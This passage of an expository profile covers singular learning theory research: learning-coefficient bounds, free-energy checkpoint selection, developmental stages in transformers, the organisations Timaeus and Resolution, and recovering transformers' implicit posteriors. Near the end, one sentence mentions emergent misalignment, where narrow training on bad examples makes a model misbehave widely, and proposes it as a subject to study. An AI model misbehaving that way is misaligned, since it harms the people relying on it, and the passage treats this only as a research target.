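*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, March 2026) gives an upper bound on the LLC for networks with one hidden layer of any width and a smooth activation function. Kurumadani explains the bound as a shopping problem. For a tanh network with one input, one output and 128 hidden units learning the zero function, the budget is 128, the number of incoming weights. The shop has one item at each of the prices 1, 3, 5 and so on, which are the orders of the nonzero derivatives of tanh at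 zero. The first eleven items cost 121, and the remaining 7 buys 7/23 of the next one. Half the number of items bought, 5.65, is the upper bound on the LLC at the point where all the weights are zero. The bound matches the exact values known from earlier work when the network has one input, but it can be too high when there are more.

### Is the degeneracy singular?

*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* uses the same tanh network as its main example. The post accepts that the volume of low-loss settings governs Bayesian generalisation and that λ̂ is a sound way to measure that volume. It rejects the usual explanation that the measured value comes from the geometry of an exact singularity.

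The reason is that the faint, fast-oscillating components of the network's output become detectable only gradually as the data set grows. Each detectable component adds at most 1/2 to λ̂, and their number grows only with the square of log n, so the measured value should rise slowly instead of settling at the true λ. A sampling experiment in the post agrees with this. If the true λ is 64, as the post states, at least 128 components must be detectable before λ̂ can settle there.

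Kurumadani's bound and the values that Wei and Lau list both contradict that figure. If λ is at most 5.65, about twelve components are enough. The number of components grows with the square of log n, so the required log n falls by a factor of about 3.3. By this rough calculation, a requirement of 10²⁰ examples would become roughly 10⁶. A million examples is still a lot for a network with 256 weights, so the general point about finite data holds.

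*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* makes a separate argument using matrix factorisation, where a network has to reproduce a target matrix as a product of two smaller ones. The theory predicts a low coefficient if some of the target's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In weight matrices from real networks, most singular values fall off gradually, roughly as a power law, with no gap between the values that count as zero and the rest. The post argues that the singular approximation then gets even the leading-order growth of free energy wrong.

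The deep linear tests recover the theoretical coefficients with at most a million examples, but they do not answer this objection, because the data come from a linear network of the same design and the singularities are therefore exact. A better reply is that some degeneracy remains however poorly the network matches the data, because rescaling a ReLU unit never changes the output. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* allows for such symmetries but considers their effect small compared with the measured effect.

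Researchers have already moved towards the critics' interpretation in practice. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* treats nβ as a tunable setting rather than fixing it at n/log n. A larger nβ restricts the sampler to smaller losses, so nβ sets the scale at which the sampler measures degeneracy. On this view, λ̂ is an effective complexity at a chosen scale. It can still rank networks, but it need not equal the λ in Watanabe's theorems.

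### Choosing a checkpoint to fine-tune

Developers often pretrain a network on a large data set and then fine-tune it on a smaller one for a particular task. In *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints* (2024), Michael Munn, a researcher at Google, and Wei also apply local free energy to choosing the saved version of the pretrained network, or checkpoint, that will adapt best. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Leveraging Free Energy in Pretraining Model Selection for Improved Fine-Tuning*, and the final one appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025.

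Their ideal criterion is the free energy of the new task near the checkpoint. For m examples of the new task, this is approximately mK + λ log m, where K is the lowest expected error on that task near the checkpoint and λ is the task's local learning coefficient. A low value means many parameter settings near the checkpoint work well for the new task. But developers may not know the new task during pretraining, so Munn and Wei use the free energy on the pretraining data instead.

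They justify this with an upper bound on the new task's free energy. The bound requires that the local coefficient be no larger on the new task than on the pretraining task, and that no example be more than M times as likely in the new data as in the pretraining data. If pretraining covers only horses and the new task only cars, M is infinite and the bound is useless. Even when M is finite, a checkpoint with a smaller upper bound does not necessarily have a smaller free energy on the new task.

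The criterion can rank a checkpoint above one with a lower pretraining loss. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one checkpoint's loss is higher by 0.01 but its local coefficient is lower by 100, and that M is 5. This simpler checkpoint ranks higher only if m/log m is below 100/(5 × 0.01) = 2,000, which means fewer than about 20,000 examples of the new task.

Munn and Wei tested the idea by pretraining ResNet-18 on 64 classes of images and fine-tuning it on 20 others. They estimated free energy as n times the average loss of networks sampled around the checkpoint. In one test they fine-tuned on most of the images from all 20 classes, and in the other they used many small tasks with five classes and five training images per class. They compared free energy with geometric complexity, which measures how sharply a network's output varies with its input, and neural collapse, the tendency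 of images from one class to end up with nearly identical internal features. These are the correlations with accuracy after fine-tuning:

| Measured before fine-tuning | All 20 classes | Five images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Geometric complexity | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Neural collapse | −0.63 | −0.19 |

Free energy was the best predictor in both tests, but its lead over geometric complexity was small when fine-tuning data were plentiful. Its larger lead with 25 training images fits the theory, in which complexity matters more when m is small. Experiments with another image collection, mini-ImageNet, and another architecture, VGG, gave similar results. As in the earlier ResNet experiments, the checkpoints came from training with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum, so these choices may also have affected accuracy in other ways.

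Munn and Wei prove a link between free energy and accuracy only for Bayesian fine-tuning, which few developers use. They acknowledge that sampling remains difficult for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. They suggest looking instead for low-compute training choices that lower the free energy, so that developers would not have to measure it.

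## Stages of training, Timaeus and Bayesian transformers

The free energy formula also predicts how learning proceeds as data accumulate. In a regular model, the posterior narrows steadily around one parameter setting, but in a singular model it can shift from one region of parameter space to another within a small range of sample sizes. Watanabe's theory treats this shift as a phase transition. Wei and several co-authors looked for these transitions in small networks, both in the posterior and in ordinary training.

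### A worked crossover

Suppose one region of parameter space has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, while another has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 20. If we ignore lower-order terms, the simpler region holds most of the posterior until 0.01n = 15 log n, at about n = 14,360.

The switch is quick because the ratio of the two posterior probabilities is the exponential of the difference in free energy. Near the crossover, each new example changes that difference by about 0.009. The odds therefore go from about 99 to 1 for the simpler region, some 500 examples before the crossover, to about 99 to 1 against it some 500 examples after. The lower-order terms mostly affect the timing. If they added 10 units to the second region's free energy, for instance because the prior gave it little volume, the switch would come about 1,100 examples later.

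### Polygons in a toy model

Chen, Lau and colleagues, including Wei and Murfet, tested this prediction in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), using a network small enough to analyse by hand. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. This network is trained to compress six inputs, only one of which is nonzero at a time, to two numbers and then reconstruct all six. Its weights assign each input an arrow in the plane. In the best solution the researchers analysed, the six arrows point to the corners of a regular hexagon. In a worse one, five arrows form a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input.

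For these two solutions, the LLC is half the number of directions in parameter space that affect the loss. The network has 12 weights and six biases. Rotating the whole hexagon doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions and an LLC of 8.5. In the pentagon, the ignored input's two weights and its bias can also vary without effect, which leaves 14 directions and an LLC of 7. The pentagon has a lower LLC but a higher loss (0.0687, compared with 0.0482 for the hexagon), so the posterior should concentrate on the pentagon when data are scarce and on the hexagon when they are plentiful.

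Chen and colleagues predicted a switch at about 600 examples. They sampled the posterior for ten data sets of each size, sorted the samples by polygon, and found that the hexagon became dominant between 600 and 700. This is good agreement for a formula that holds only for large n. The smaller terms matter at this scale, because the leading terms alone, with the two losses and LLCs above, would predict a switch at about 445. Below 400 examples, the sorting was too uncertain to test the theory.

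Gradient training differs in that the data set stays the same size while the weights change. Chen and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 examples, starting near a square so that the runs would pass through several poor solutions. The loss stayed on plateaus and fell suddenly between them. The plateaus matched solutions they had already classified, mostly variants of the square and the pentagon, and the estimated LLC rose at each drop in loss. Another 400 runs, started from posterior samples, settled on the same plateaus. For the most degenerate solutions, the LLC estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true value, so only their order is informative.

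Based on these results, the authors proposed the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size n. This can hold only if the LLC rises as the loss falls. If the new solution had both a lower loss and a lower LLC, the posterior would favour it at every n, ignoring the smaller terms, and so would never switch. The observed transitions meet this condition, although the smaller terms left the analysis inconclusive for two of them.

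Not every switch in the posterior has a counterpart in training. The clearest one, from pentagon to hexagon, never appeared in training. A barrier of high loss may separate the two solutions, or the jump may just be rare. The experiments show that the same solutions shape both the posterior and training, but the posterior did not predict which switches would occur in training, or when.

### Stages in two transformers

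In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues looked for similar structure in transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* accepted the final version in July 2025 under a new title, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Murfet proposed using the LLC to divide training into stages. Wei advised on technical questions, including the assumptions behind LLC estimation, and helped with the writing.

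One of the two models has about three million parameters and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. It consists of two layers of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The other has about 50,000 parameters and does linear regression. It reads a series of pairs (x, y), where y is the product of x with a hidden vector t plus noise, and predicts y for a new x. Since t changes from one sequence to the next, the model must estimate t from the examples in its input without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning.

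Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at many points in training, smoothed the resulting curve and looked for plateaus, which they took as the boundaries between stages. The first version of the paper added a second check. It followed the model's outputs on fixed inputs along their three main directions of variation, and found sharp turns in this path near several of the boundaries. The authors then searched each stage for changes in what the model did and how it did it:

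| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| Language 2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses position; learns common short phrases |
| Language 3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| Language 4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads form |
| Language 5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | Nothing found |
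| Regression 1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Ignores the examples and predicts zero |
| Regression 2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns in context |
| Regression 3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| Regression 4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same, as many weights shrink to zero |
| Regression 5 | 500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | Nothing found |

Previous-token heads and induction heads work together to continue repeated text. If "Susan Wei" has appeared once, a previous-token head records at "Wei" that the token before it was "Susan". When "Susan" appears again, an induction head finds that record and raises the probability of "Wei". Researchers at Anthropic described this circuit in 2022. The new study shows that the model first uses simpler strategies, and that the two kinds of heads start to connect before their attention patterns visibly change.

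The regression model gives the best example of a change that the LLC shows and the loss does not. During its third and fourth stages, the loss fell by only 0.12, less than 5% of its total decline, while the LLC fell by 56, a third of what it had gained. Meanwhile, the model became less able to learn in context from inputs much larger than those typical in training. Many weights in its final normalisation layer, which rescales the signal before the output, went to zero, so the output no longer depended on many other parameters. This may explain part of the fall in the LLC. Statistics based on the Hessian did not clearly show the boundaries between these stages.

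These two stages are hard for the theory to explain. Loss and LLC fell together, so the leading terms of the free energy formula favour the later model at every sample size, and there is no crossover to explain the change. Hoogland and colleagues note that a lower LLC reduces free energy, but they consider a full explanation of such stages an open problem. The language model's third stage is weaker evidence, because its LLC fell by only 1.6 after rising by almost 49.

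The match between stages and structures is also partly a result of how Hoogland and colleagues looked for it. They chose what to measure after finding the boundaries, or borrowed measures from earlier work on the same circuit, and two of the ten stages remain unexplained. They also applied the estimator throughout training, although the LLC is defined only at a minimum. Repeated runs with other random seeds gave similar stages, so the boundaries are probably not noise. But they did not change the LLC to see whether the structure changed with it, and they leave that causal question to later work.

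### Timaeus and developmental interpretability

The transformer study came out of a new organisation, Timaeus. Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel began planning the organisation in June 2023 and announced it in late October, with a grant of $142,000 through the funding platform Manifund. According to its founding announcement, Timaeus aims to use ideas from mathematics and the sciences to solve technical problems in AI alignment. Singular learning theory was one of its two initial subjects.

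The other was developmental interpretability, which studies a network's internal structures by following the stages in which they form, whereas most interpretability research analyzes a finished network. The founders hoped that if important structures form at identifiable transitions, developers could detect a dangerous capability or value as it emerged and prevent it from developing. They said the plan's main weakness was that nobody knew how common such transitions were, or whether they were a good target for alignment work. About four months later, Timaeus had adopted the term "developmental stages". It no longer expected all structure to form in stages that the theory could define, but thought enough of it did to make the approach viable.

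Several of Wei's co-authors have worked at Timaeus, but its founding announcement and her papers with its researchers show her only as a collaborator. The announcement lists Murfet as research director, Hoogland as executive director and George Wang as a research assistant, and Zach Furman joined as another assistant. The announcement lists Wei under "Friends and Collaborators", separately from staff and advisers, and says that inclusion does not imply endorsement of Timaeus's views. The papers give only a university affiliation for her, first Melbourne and then Monash.

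Timaeus researchers have since continued work on the coefficient without Wei. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) measured it for individual attention heads and followed how the heads took on different roles during training. *Patterning* (2026), by Wang and Murfet, starts from a desired internal structure and works out which training data would produce it, reversing the usual aim of interpretability. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* uses a related measurement to study how networks that learn from physical data respond to small changes in the data distribution.

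In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute started a larger non-profit called Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*), which they soon renamed Resolution. Murfet and Hoogland are among its founders, though Murfet still gave Timaeus as an affiliation on a paper that July. Resolution has since received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. It plans to pursue several approaches, including singular learning theory. Its founders expect the theory to help them decide when to intervene during training, but not what behaviour to aim for, which they leave to other methods.

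### Transformers as Bayesian predictors

Wei's recent work addresses a different Bayesian question. Singular learning theory concerns a posterior over a network's weights, but a transformer with fixed weights can also behave as if it held a posterior over the hidden process that produced its input. For example, to predict well, the regression model above needs an estimate of t that improves with each pair it reads.

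Aswadi and colleagues study this in Bayes-filtered transformers. Each training sequence is generated from a new hidden task drawn from a prior, and the transformer learns to predict each symbol from those before it. The predictor with the lowest possible loss applies Bayes' rule to the tasks and averages their predictions, weighted by posterior probability. A perfectly trained transformer would match this predictor, but a real one only comes close, so Aswadi and colleagues ask which prior and posterior it has learned.

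Their first example is a coin. The hidden task is the probability θ of a one, and the prior is uniform between 0 and 1. After 5 ones and 27 zeros, Bayes' rule gives a posterior proportional to θ⁵(1 − θ)²⁷, which statisticians call Beta(6, 28). Its mean is 6/34, or about 0.18, and its standard deviation is about 0.06. The transformer never outputs this distribution, only a probability for the next symbol. Predictive Monte Carlo, a method that Sandra Fortini and Sonia Petrone introduced, recovers the distribution as follows:

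1. Give the transformer the 32 observed symbols.
2. Draw the next symbol from its predicted probabilities, add it to the sequence, and continue for a long time.
3. Calculate the proportion of ones in the whole sequence. This is one sample of θ.
4. Return to the original 32 symbols and repeat many times. The samples together approximate the posterior.

The method works because each prediction depends on the symbols already generated. If the first few happen to be ones, the transformer raises its estimate of θ, and that continuation tends to finish with a higher proportion of ones. Different continuations settle at different proportions, and their spread reflects the transformer's uncertainty. A model that always predicted 0.18, whatever it had generated, would finish every long continuation with a proportion near 0.18. De Finetti's theorem justifies the method formally. If the order of the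 symbols does not affect a sequence's probability, the sequence behaves like tosses of a coin with an unknown but fixed θ.

In the experiment, the samples closely matched Beta(6, 28). Starting from an empty sequence gave samples from the prior, which were close to uniform. A single prediction could not have distinguished Beta(6, 28) from Beta(3, 14), which has the same mean but is more spread out. Predictive Monte Carlo also uses only predictions, but it uses a long enough sequence of them to tell the two distributions apart.

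Aswadi and colleagues then turned to two findings from earlier studies of transformers trained on a fixed set of M tasks. A transformer can memorise the set and consider only those M tasks, or it can generalise and allow for every task in the wider distribution they came from. Researchers had found that transformers generalise when M is large enough, even though memorising gives the lowest training loss. They had also found that at intermediate M, transformers generalise first and memorise later, which is called transient generalisation.

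Both effects appeared in the recovered posteriors for all three families of tasks: drawing coloured balls from urns, linear regression, and Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before. As M increased, the posterior moved from the memorising solution towards the generalising one. Transient generalisation appeared with 32 tasks for urns and regression, and with eight for Markov chains. This mostly confirms what others had found by comparing predictions. For urns, however, the effect of M appeared in the posterior but not in the predictions for prompts of the length tested.

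When the regression model had learned only eight tasks and received a prompt from a different task, the recovered posterior matched neither solution. The method's main weakness is that Aswadi and colleagues cannot tell whether the model was using some third posterior here or the method failed. De Finetti's theorem applies to the ideal predictor, but nobody has proved that a trained transformer satisfies its conditions even approximately.

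The same difficulty affects TabPFN, a widely used Bayes-filtered transformer that makes predictions from small tables of data. Wei's student Kenyon Ng and colleagues adapted a closely related sampling method to TabPFN. Other researchers have tried to verify the required conditions, but their attempts have needed so much sampling that they remain inconclusive.

It is also unknown whether predictive Monte Carlo would work on large language models. Aswadi and colleagues suggest using Bayes-filtered transformers as simplified stand-ins, for example to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. If the hidden task were a persona, researchers could track how the model's belief about its persona changed during such training. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funded the work. In the same month, Wei and Murfet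 published *Elicitation without Backpropagation* with Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026). It examines how prompts shift such a model's implicit beliefs.
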